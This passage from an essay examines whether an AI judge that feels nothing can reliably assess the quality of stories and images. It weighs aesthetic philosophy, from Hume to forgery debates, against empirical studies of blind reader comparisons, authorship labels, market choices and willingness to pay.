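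Other philosophers hold that an aesthetic judgement is a state of appreciation, so judging a work to be good means responding to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this largely settles the dispute by definition, since no optimist thinks that merely being told a painting is good can make someone appreciate it. By the same definition, an AI model that felt nothing would make no aesthetic judgements, even if it picked the better story every time. Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus deny that they are merely choosing a definition, because they think our talk of beauty typically expresses appreciation. But they allow that it sometimes expresses a belief, and that we can properly get such beliefs from other people. A true belief about which of two manuscripts is better is enough to choose between them.

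The definition does reveal a problem with how AI judges write. If a judge explains its score by calling a story "deeply moving", most readers will assume that the story moved the judge. If the judge felt nothing, that assumption is false, even if the score is accurate.

### Predicting a response without having one

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a system without feelings can predict human responses to pictures. The researchers used 180 computer vision models, many of them built to recognise objects, and described the models as machines that "only see and cannot feel". Each model converts a picture into a long list of numbers. The researchers fitted a formula to predict people's average rating of a picture's beauty from those numbers, and always tested it on a picture they had left out of the fitting.

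On a set of 900 photographs, the object-recognition models' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the average human rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of the individual raters, 74% had a lower correlation with the average of the other raters. On a second set of pictures, which included art, no rater did as well as the typical model.

The result shows that a system can predict a response without having it, but the formula had to be fitted to human ratings. It also worked much better for faces, where the correlation in the second set averaged 0.88, than for art, where it averaged 0.45 and the human raters agreed least. When Conwell and colleagues fitted the formula to one person's ratings at a time, the average correlation for beauty was 0.43, and for one participant it was slightly negative. Average ratings are easier to predict than one person's because individual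 quirks cancel out. The models were therefore good at predicting popular taste, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks trained critics set the standard.

A language model can give a rating directly, without the formula that Conwell and colleagues had to fit. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the beauty of 347 images on a nine-point scale. All three were leading models in mid-2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. On average, the models' ratings were closer to a given person's ratings than other people's were. A rater can achieve this just by giving typical ratings, which are closer to most people's ratings than those people's ratings are to each other.

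The same study also collected reports of emotions and of sensations in seven parts of the body. When people found an image more beautiful, they tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen. Most of the models showed no such pattern, and many reported less sensation in the hands and feet for images they rated as more beautiful. These answers can't show whether the models felt anything. But the models' beauty ratings were fairly close to people's even though their reported sensations were very different, so the ratings don't seem to have depended on matching the human bodily response.

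The best evidence that feeling matters comes from people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) had 757 people rate the feeling of beauty they got from photographs in the same set of 900, then measured how anhedonic they were. None of the most anhedonic participants had an average rating above the overall median of 5 out of 7, while half of the other participants did. This supports the view that feeling intense beauty requires feeling intense pleasure.

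Participants were told to report only their feelings, so the study doesn't show that anhedonic people are bad at telling which pictures are beautiful. A person who scores every picture two points lower than everyone else can still rank them in the same order. A test of that ability would ask anhedonic participants which pictures other people find most beautiful and measure how often they were right.

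Research on music comes a little closer to such a test. *Influence of Background Musical Emotions on Attention in Congenital Amusia* reports that people with amusia, a lifelong difficulty in processing pitch, found the emotions in pieces of music less intense than other listeners did but identified them about as accurately. Some other studies found that people with amusia were worse at identifying these emotions. Recognising that a piece of music is sad is also easier than judging whether it is good.

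### A language model against Hume's five marks

Some people argue that a language model comes closer to Hume's ideal of the true judge than any human critic, even though Hume based taste on feeling and might be expected to exclude a machine that has none. Their argument is strongest on practice and comparison, two of the qualities he required in a judge.

A model has had more practice than any person in terms of quantity, because it has processed more stories and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hume also wanted a critic to return to the same work, since a first impression is often hurried and confused. A model can assess a story 30 times, as the models in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* did with each response, but each assessment is another first reading unless the prompt includes its earlier notes. Averaging the assessments removes some random error, but a person rereading a story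 already knows the ending and can see how the author prepared for it.

When comparing works, the model can draw on more traditions and periods than most critics know. Asking it to compare works directly also helps. *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025) had general-purpose models judge artworks against each other in a tournament, whereas earlier systems had scored each work separately. Using this method, the models did much better than existing systems built to assess images.

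Of Hume's marks of a good judge, good sense depends least on feeling. He describes it as reason, and thinks taste needs it even if it isn't part of taste. The invented AI judge showed some good sense when it noticed the mistake in the widow's age. Good sense also includes judging whether a work achieves its purpose, and the text alone may not reveal that purpose.

Freedom from prejudice is harder to assess. Hume asks critics to forget their own circumstances as far as they can, and a model seems to have few to forget, since it has no friends or rivals among the contributors. But it can inherit the prejudices of the people who wrote its training material and rated its answers, and it may apply them to every manuscript at every magazine that uses it. Abe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models produced stereotyped ratings when asked to rate images as members of various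 demographic groups would. In their own experiment, the models rated images about 1.3 or 1.4 points higher than people did. The gap was nearly the same across the scale, so it would mislead someone who wanted an absolute score but would make little difference to the choice between two images.

Delicacy is the most disputed mark, because it includes feeling the effect of what one notices. A chemical sensor could have detected the iron from the key in Hume's wine story without tasting anything. But the man who tasted the iron also knew that it made the wine slightly worse, because he liked the wine less. The sensor's owner would have to learn that from people who drink wine. Similarly, a language model might detect a shift in a story's rhythm that most readers miss, but still depend on what it has learned from readers to tell whether the shift is a fault or a strength.

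### The missing premise

If appreciating a story requires feeling its effect, a judge that feels nothing can't appreciate one. But it might still give accurate verdicts, unless only a judge who feels a work's effect can reliably tell whether it is good. Neither Kant nor Wollheim establishes that feeling is necessary for this, and the results from Conwell and colleagues count against that claim for average ratings of photographs.

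The premise is more plausible for work unlike anything people have responded to before. When Conwell and colleagues fitted their formula to landscapes in one set of pictures, its predictions for landscapes in the other set correlated with people's ratings at about 0.45. When they fitted it to faces, the correlation across the other set's categories fell to about 0.06, so the predictions were almost useless. A language model might similarly misjudge a story in a new form, because it learned from people's responses to other things. The editor doesn't have this problem, since she can read the story and notice how it affects her.

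Her response may be a poor guide too, because readers often dislike a new form until they get used to it. To find out who judges better, researchers would need to choose whose later responses count as the right answer, then give the same unfamiliar stories to editors and AI judges. The AI judges might do worse, but we couldn't predict that just from their lack of feeling.

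## Experiments with readers: blind comparisons and stated authorship

Anyone who tests an AI judge against human responses needs to know how much readers agree with each other, and whether they like a story less once they learn that a machine wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge writing by AI models.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with three AI models. The writers and the models wrote short passages imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Cormac McCarthy. Both received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no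 time limit.

The summary gave both sides the events, so the contest tested only their sentences, voice and point of view. Neither side could make a choice like the unfinished ending that the magazine editor admired.

The researchers tested models with prompting and with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. For prompting, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the instructions without further training. For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the descriptions. They left the passages on which they had based the contest out of the training, and checked that no model had copied its author's sentences.

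The 28 writers were also the expert readers, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online research panel. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair blind. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. When judging style, they could also see the original. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI passage in 70 of 100 pairs, the odds of choosing AI are 70/30, or 2.33, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means readers chose AI and human passages equally often, and a ratio below 1 means they chose the human passages more often.

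An odds ratio of 5.4 means that readers chose AI 2.3 times as often as human writing (in 70% of pairs against 30%), not 5.4 times as often. In this design, the odds ratio is the square of the ratio between those two percentages. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' verdict on prompted AI as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing, but the experts chose the human passages only about two and a half to three times as often as the AI passages. The table converts each odds ratio into the percentage of pairs in which readers chose AI.

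| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI's share | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred human writing to the work of prompted models, while general readers leaned towards the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, though the experts' preference on quality was narrow. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to the AI winning about 52% to 63% of pairs. The result also rests on only 30 AI passages, one for each author, because each AI passage was compared with three human ones.

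The later paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon seems to draw on the same expert judgements, since the 28 writers, the 50 authors and the levels of agreement all match, so it doesn't count as a replication. But it shows how much the method of counting can change a result. Experts in that paper preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, compared with the 73% implied by the odds ratio, and preferred fine-tuned AI in 62%, compared with 58%. The larger figures fit a count in which each pair goes to the majority of its three experts, a method that exaggerates any lean the experts have.

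Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that the experts disliked. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less the experts liked it, whereas general readers hardly minded. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, and clichés and two other features of style together accounted for only about 25%, so the experts must have been objecting to much else.

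The general readers liked clear, easy prose and the experts attended to technique, which helps explain the split. A cliché could please one group and annoy the other without either having misread it. A familiar phrase takes no thought, so it helps someone who wants to follow the story quickly, but it disappoints someone hoping for a fresh observation.

### A majority of readers who barely agree

Experts agreed with each other about the quality of the prompted passages more than general readers did, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.41 compared with 0.08. Two experts picked at random would agree on about 77 pairs in 100, compared with 61 by chance. Two general readers would agree on about 55, compared with 51 by chance. The general readers' overall lean towards AI is still well established, because it is an average over nearly 3,000 judgements.

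Very different groups of readers could produce these numbers. In one group, 57 of every 100 readers might always prefer the smoother AI passage and the other 43 always prefer the human one. In another, readers might have little preference, and each might pick the AI passage 57% of the time, more or less at random. Either way, AI passages get 57% of the votes and kappa is close to 0, because knowing which pair a reader is looking at doesn't help predict the vote.

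Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by showing people the same pairs again a month later. Readers with settled tastes would mostly repeat their choices, and indifferent readers often wouldn't. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and they checked for written reasons that contradicted the reader's choice. These checks should catch many careless readers, but they could miss careful readers who had no preference.

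The magazine editor would want to know whether her subscribers have settled tastes or are indifferent. If their tastes are settled and split 57 to 43, printing only smooth stories would disappoint 43% of them with every issue, so she has a reason to print both kinds. If they are indifferent, she can choose on other grounds. A report that gave only majority verdicts would hide the split and could make the preference look decisive. If each of 19 readers had an independent 57% chance of picking the AI passage, AI would win the vote on about 73% of pairs.

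The experts' verdict on fine-tuned AI has nearly the opposite pattern. They preferred AI to people by only 58 to 42, but their kappa for quality rose to 0.67, so two experts would agree on roughly 84 pairs in 100. The split was fairly close because the experts mostly agreed that the AI's passage was better in some pairs and the person's in others.

It is less certain what the experts were agreeing about, since nearly all of them had studied creative writing at the same kind of programme. Chakrabarty and Dhillon open their paper with the critic Mark McGurl's history of these programmes, which changed their slogan from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Experts trained under the older slogan might have agreed just as firmly on different winners.

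### Newer models and smaller tests

The three models in the contest date from 2024 and have all been replaced by newer ones, so the experts' dislike of prompted AI may be out of date. The fine-tuning result is more likely to still be true, because later models are unlikely to be worse at learning an author's style, but confirming it would require repeating the test with expert readers.

More recent blind tests have used general readers. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their own finding. With that many readers, the quiz measures preferences for its passages precisely, at least among people who choose to take quizzes about AI, but it is weak evidence about other passages.

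PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence that has the same problem. Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess whether a person or AI wrote each one. He and three other professional authors wrote four of them, and ChatGPT 5 wrote the rest. According to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people took part, and three of the four top-rated stories were by AI. On average, readers correctly identified the origin of about three of the eight stories, while random guessing would average four.

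*AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* calls 964 a statistically significant number of people. But a claim about AI and human writing also depends on the number of stories, and there were only four of each. A random ranking of the eight stories would put AI in at least three of the top four places about 24% of the time. The result is still striking, because the competitors were established authors and their readers were fans of the genre. It would be much stronger with 40 stories and the same 964 readers.

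In an even smaller study, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, without knowing who or what wrote each one. If all 20 had chosen a favourite at random, about 13 would have chosen an AI story, because two of the three stories were by AI. Farrell also used only one human-written story, so the results can't separate readers' opinion of human writing from their opinion of that story.

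None of these blind comparisons tests the detection claim, that only humans can reliably tell which things are good. They use readers' choices to measure quality, so the readers can't turn out to be wrong, and they include no AI judge to compare with the readers. The comparisons can test a belief that often accompanies the detection claim, that people who read without prejudice will prefer work by a human. The experts' verdict supported that belief for prompted AI but went against it for fine-tuned AI.

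To test the detection claim, researchers would have to give the same pairs to an AI judge and decide beforehand whose choices count as correct. On the prompted passages, an AI judge that always preferred the AI text would match general readers 57% of the time but experts only 27% of the time.

### Telling readers who wrote it

After the contest, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that a machine had written passages they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing. Some began to question their criteria for good writing. Others decided that the purpose of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it rather than the quality of the result. They may have been correcting a mistake or looking for a reason to take back an embarrassing vote.

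Blind comparisons can't show which, because readers don't know who the author is while judging. In August 2026 the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* published an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University that varied the actual author and the stated author separately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, and that some of the labels were false. *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the paper with 1,498 readers in this experiment, reports that each person read a story by either a human or an AI. The researchers told half of the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had.

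Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), and believing that a human had written the story added about 3%. (Each reader saw only one story and so could not compare them, although the newspaper says everyone read all six.) The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings. If the effects of story and label simply add together, an honestly labelled AI story would still have been rated about 3% higher than an honestly labelled human story.

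Weisberg suggests that AI writing did well because it is clearer and easier to process. The AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left more for readers to infer. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who took no part in the study, told journalists that language models learn to be a kind of average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone.

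If Jones is right, average ratings may make AI writing look better than it is. Suppose half the readers give a bold story 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 4, while everyone gives an inoffensive story 7. The inoffensive story has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, although half the readers much prefer the bold one. An editor looking for a story that people will remember the next day might care more about the number of 9s. This is one reason to publish the spread of the ratings with the average.

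The six stories raise the same doubt as Lawrence's eight. Another set of human stories might have done better, so the 6% advantage could partly depend on which stories Sears and Weisberg used. But differences between the stories can't explain the effect of the label, because readers saw the same stories under both labels.

About 900 other people read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written them. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. *Bot or not* describes the guesses as no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. These results seem to conflict with the experts' strong reaction to prompted AI in the imitation contest. However, saying one knows a lot about fiction is very different from having years of training in writing it, and a reader can also dislike traits of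 AI writing without knowing that AI wrote it.

Other studies have found that readers mark a text down when they think AI wrote it. In the largest project, University of Michigan researchers ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. In the first five, people rated poems and short stories by ChatGPT for quality, creativity and enjoyment. Participants who knew that AI had written them gave lower ratings. Across the experiments, the best explanation was that they found the writing less authentic. They were just as harsh when a human author had used AI as a tool as when AI had written alone. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* adds that the researchers found the effect very hard to reduce.

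AI wrote all the texts in those first five experiments, so the participants were suspicious of writing that was in fact by AI. But the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which people gave stories with an AI label poor ratings even when the author was human.

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people judge the same texts with no labels, with true labels and with false labels. People favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and AI judges showed a larger bias.

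It is less clear whether readers are penalising AI or rewarding humans. In Sears and Weisberg's rating experiment, as *Bot or not* describes it, every reader was told either that a human had written the story or that ChatGPT had. The 3% difference could therefore be a bonus for the human label, a penalty for the AI label, or some of each, and only a group with no label could show which. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, studied persuasive writing, such as advertisements, and found that people favoured work they believed was human rather than disliking work they believed was by AI. Fiction could be different, since few people expect an advertisement to be authentic.

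### The forged Vermeer

An authorship label informs people's judgement if authorship is part of what they are judging, or evidence about it, and biases their judgement if it makes them misjudge something that it is not evidence about. Philosophers have argued about a very similar question since Han van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared *The Disciples at Emmaus* to be Vermeer's masterpiece, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. In 1945 van Meegeren confessed to painting it. Hardly anyone went on calling it a masterpiece after that, although the painting itself had not changed.

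In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), Alfred Lessing argued that whether a painting is a forgery makes no difference to its beauty, because beauty depends on what a viewer can see in it. People who stop admiring a picture when they learn who painted it may have been admiring the name. On this view, the ratings in the Michigan experiments should not have depended on what readers knew about the author, because the words were the same. The lower ratings would be a mistake, and a blind comparison would be the right way to avoid it.

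Lessing did fault the forgery for lacking originality, since van Meegeren was repeating in the twentieth century a way of painting that Vermeer had worked out in the seventeenth. But Lessing thought this failing concerned the history of art, not the beauty of the picture. The models in the imitation contest lacked originality in the same way, because Han Kang had to discover her style and a fine-tuned model only had to learn it from her books. But the 28 writers were also imitating Han Kang, so a reader who objected to the AI passages on these grounds would have to object to the human ones too.

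In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman defended the viewer who cares about a picture's origins. Suppose she has a genuine Rembrandt and a perfect copy, and can't tell them apart by looking. Goodman said that knowing which is which already makes an aesthetic difference, because it gives her reason to think there is a difference to find, and so changes how she looks. With practice she may learn to see it, as experts did with van Meegeren's forgeries. Once they had removed the forgeries from the list of Vermeers and grouped them together, the pictures began to look like one another and much less like Vermeers.

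Sears and Weisberg's results give Goodman's argument some support, since people with more experience of AI were better at recognising its stories. An honest label could help other readers acquire the same skill. But the argument applies only when two objects differ. When researchers put both labels on a single story, there is no hidden difference to discover. Goodman himself thought that literature can't be forged the way a painting can, because any accurate copy of a poem is the poem.

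A reader who rates a story lower because it is labelled as AI-written may be following a sensible rule. If most AI stories she has read turned out to be hollow on a second reading, she has some reason to expect the same of this one. A false label would make her wrong about the story, but not unreasonable. If readers are following this rule, the penalty for the label should shrink when they have time to reread the story and look for the faults they expected. If the penalty is just as large after three readings, they are probably responding to something else.

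In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Denis Dutton argued that every work of art is in some sense a performance, and that we can't appreciate a performance without knowing what the performer achieved. Suppose a listener admires the speed of a piano recording, then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the pianist didn't play that fast. Dutton thought that a forgery deceives people about its maker's achievement in the same way.

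On Dutton's account, an AI label is relevant information. A reader may admire a passage about grief partly because she thinks somebody found words for a real loss. If she lowers her rating on learning that an AI wrote it, she is correcting a mistake about what she was admiring. The Michigan finding about authenticity fits this explanation fairly well, but the finding about AI as a tool doesn't. Readers who were judging achievement should have given more credit to an author who used AI for help than to a machine working alone, but they gave no more. Perhaps they couldn't tell how much the author had contributed and assumed it was little. But the result looks to me more like a general aversion to anything involving AI than an assessment of who did what.

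Labels can also change what readers find in a text. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. People who thought the poet had written the metaphors rated them as more meaningful, understood them faster and produced richer interpretations. They found more in the words because they assumed that somebody had meant something by them. If quality depends partly on what a work gives its readers, the metaphors may really have been better for those readers, although a false attribution could have produced the same benefit.

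Asking readers separately whether the plot contains contradictions, how much they enjoyed the story, and how impressive an achievement they think it is would help researchers distinguish bias from information. An AI label has no bearing on whether a widow's age changes from 71 to 74, so if it makes readers report contradictions that aren't there, it is biasing them under any theory. A drop in enjoyment is harder to call a mistake, because a reader who enjoys a story less after hearing about the AI is still reporting her enjoyment truthfully. Dutton would expect the label to affect how impressive an achievement readers think the story is.

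Experiments with labels can therefore show how well people detect quality only after someone defines what quality includes. If quality lies entirely in the text, a 13.7-point swing between labels is an error, and human judges are less reliable than blind tests suggest. If quality includes the author's achievement, some of the swing may be correct, and the blind judges lacked a relevant fact. The ratings can't settle which view is right. For the same reason, they can't test the constitution claim, which doesn't specify whether the people responding should know who the author is.

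The choice may be easier for the magazine editor. Her subscribers will see a name above every story, so if she wants to know what they will enjoy, a test with truthful labels is closer to their situation than a blind one. If she is judging a competition that hides entrants' names, she should trust the blind test.

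## What consumers' choices can and cannot settle

The magazine editor could print both widow stories and see which one her subscribers finish, recommend or pay to read again, without asking them to rate either. If they chose the AI judge's pick, she might concede that the AI had been right. Any dispute between a human judge and an AI judge could be settled the same way, by what the work's intended audience chooses, pays for and returns to.

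This proposal combines two ideas from economics. Revealed preference is what people show they want through their choices, payments and time, as opposed to what they say they want. Paul Samuelson made the idea precise in 1938. If a reader buys story A when she could have had story B for the same price or less, she has revealed that she prefers A. To be consistent, she must not buy B on another day when she could also afford A. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices should determine what producers make. It is a version of the authority claim because it is about whose wants should count, whereas revealed preference measures what people want. A person can accept that sales reveal what readers want and still think that a prize jury should ignore sales.

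One argument for the proposal is that readers spend time or money on their choices. A reader can give a difficult novel five stars because she wants to be the kind of person who enjoys it, but she is less likely to spend three evenings reading it for that reason. Subscribers also have no stake in whether the editor or the AI judge wins, while a panel of editors might favor the editor and a panel of AI models might favor the AI. Readers don't have to agree, because each can buy a different story.

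But readers can choose only from published stories. If the editor rejects every story the AI judge prefers, her sales figures can't show that she was wrong. Sales can help settle the dispute only if both judges' picks reach readers on equal terms.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that only people who have experienced both of two pleasures can judge which is more desirable. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them prefer, provided they aren't choosing out of moral duty. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill was comparing kinds of pleasure rather than individual works, but his rule is easy to apply to works. For example, someone who has read only stories with tidy endings can't tell us whether untidy ones are worse.

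The rule is hard to apply. Reading both widow stories takes less than an hour, but learning to enjoy stories like the first may take years. The people who spend those years are probably the ones who liked such stories to begin with, so their preference may not come from experience. Mill suggested that people who know both pleasures but choose the lower one have lost the capacity for the higher one through disuse. That may be true of some people, but if we can disqualify every dissenter this way, no vote could ever go against the higher pleasure.

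An AI judge would have no vote under Mill's rule unless it experiences pleasure, but its predictions of how the voters will choose could still be right or wrong.

### A test on disputed pairs

Suppose the editor and an AI judge separately choose the better story in several hundred pairs. Researchers set aside the pairs where the two agree, because those can't show who judges better. For each remaining pair, they ask a different reader which story she would rather have, without telling her who wrote the stories or which one the editor and the AI chose. Because each reader judges only one pair, a person with unusual taste affects only one result.

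If neither judge is better at anticipating readers, each should win about half the disputes. Suppose that the true split is 60% to 40%. The researchers want only a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the judges are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (80% power). The number of disputed pairs they need is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

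The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With 194 disputed pairs, a judge has to win about 111 for the result to be statistically significant. If the two judges agree on 70% of pairs, the researchers will need about 650 pairs to find 194 disputes. Detecting a true split of 55% to 45% would take about 780 disputed pairs.

If the AI judge won 116 of the 194, it would have predicted these readers' choices better than this editor did. That would count against the detection claim, at least where quality means value to an audience. The editor could still say the readers chose the worse stories, but only if the standard is trained critics' responses rather than her subscribers' enjoyment.

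If the editor won 116, she would have shown that she is better than this model at judging what these readers like. It wouldn't follow that only humans can judge this well, since a newer model might beat her next year.

A result of 100 to 94 would not prove that the judges are equally good, because the AI judge's true share of wins could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%. The readers could also have had no real preference and chosen at random, in which case even a perfect judge of merit would win only half the time. To rule this out, the researchers could give each pair to several readers and check whether they agree more often than chance would predict.

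### What buyers can tell, and when

The test assumes that a reader knows which story is better for her by the time she chooses. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) calls a quality that a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress, a search quality. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because she has to buy a can to find out. Her main power over the seller is then to refuse to buy the brand again.

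A story has qualities of both kinds. A shopper can sample the prose on the first page but must finish the book to learn whether the ending works. First purchases therefore partly measure the cover, the opening and the author's reputation. Repeat purchases would be more informative, but few people buy the same story twice. They buy the author's next book or renew a magazine subscription, and a renewal reflects a whole year of issues, so the editor can't tell which stories led to it.

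Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully assess even after using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use car repairs as an example. If the car runs when its owner collects it, she knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed the new engine she paid for or only a small adjustment. If she returns to the same garage for years, her loyalty is good evidence that her car runs but poor evidence that the mechanic is honest.

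Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier than their patients, which would explain some of the gap. But if the rest reflects unnecessary surgery, many patients chose operations that better-informed people would have declined. Remedies such as warranties, or rules that stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, remove the expert's reason to cheat without requiring customers to become better judges.

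Much of what people ask AI models for is a credence good. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) lists medical, financial and legal advice, and cites consumer reports finding that 62% to 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their finances. If an AI judge and a human adviser disagree about which of two answers to a pension question is better, the customer's choice will mostly show which explanation she found clearer or more reassuring. She won't know for decades how her pension turned out, and even then may not know how the other plan would have done.

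The proposal therefore works best for qualities people can inspect, fairly well for those they discover in use, and badly for expert advice. The widow stories mostly belong to the middle group. An argument for giving readers the last word on fiction doesn't automatically justify giving patients the last word on diagnoses.

### Hits and price tags

Even when people can judge a product for themselves, their choices may depend on what other people have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

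Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each of which started with no downloads and counted only its own. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so the researchers could see how the songs' popularity developed eight times from the same starting point.

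In all eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular when visitors could see the download counts. It also became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no counts. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

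*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people a reversed ranking of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

If book sales work similarly, an AI judge trained on sales figures would partly learn which books had been lucky. An editor who turned down a future bestseller may not have misjudged it. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because social influence limits how predictable hits are, however skilled the expert. The test on disputed pairs avoids this problem, since its readers don't know what anyone else chose. Music Lab is weaker evidence about expensive choices, because its downloads were free. Its measure of quality also assumes consumer sovereignty, since the "best" song was the one most people downloaded when they couldn't see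 others' choices.

What people pay can also be a poor guide to what they enjoy. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 6,175 ratings by 506 people at tastings of wines that cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. The model predicted that people without wine training would rate a wine four points lower on a 100-point scale than one that cost a tenth as much. It predicted that trained tasters would rate the more expensive wine seven points higher, although the evidence for this was weak. Price explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

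People may buy an expensive bottle as a gift or because they trust a critic. Some buyers may also enjoy the expense, since Goldstein and colleagues cite experiments in which people liked the same wine more when they believed it cost more. That enjoyment is real and might matter to a restaurant, but it would be odd to credit the winemaker with it.

The difference between trained and untrained tasters resembles the split between expert and general readers of fiction. It also illustrates the problem with Mill's competent judges. Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had changed people's taste or attracted people whose taste was already different. Giving the same people blind tastings before and after a wine course would help separate the two explanations. If the course changed their preferences, researchers would still have to decide whether it had taught them to notice something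 or just to like what their teachers liked.

### What people will pay to finish a story

Readers tend to rate a story lower when they think AI wrote it, but giving a rating requires no money and almost no time. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would also give up less money and time for such a story. All 654 participants read the first part of the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, while the other half believed that Brown had. The story broke off as its main character, a professor struggling with his novel, began replying to a student who had used AI for her ideas.

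Participants then stated the most they would give up to read the ending. They could offer up to 50 cents from a bonus and up to six minutes of typing out text. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which gives people a reason to bid honestly. After a person bids, a computer draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as that price, she gets the ending and pays the price drawn rather than her bid. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to her. Her best bid is 20, because if she bids 30 she may have to pay 25, and if she bids 10 she may miss the chance to get it for 15.

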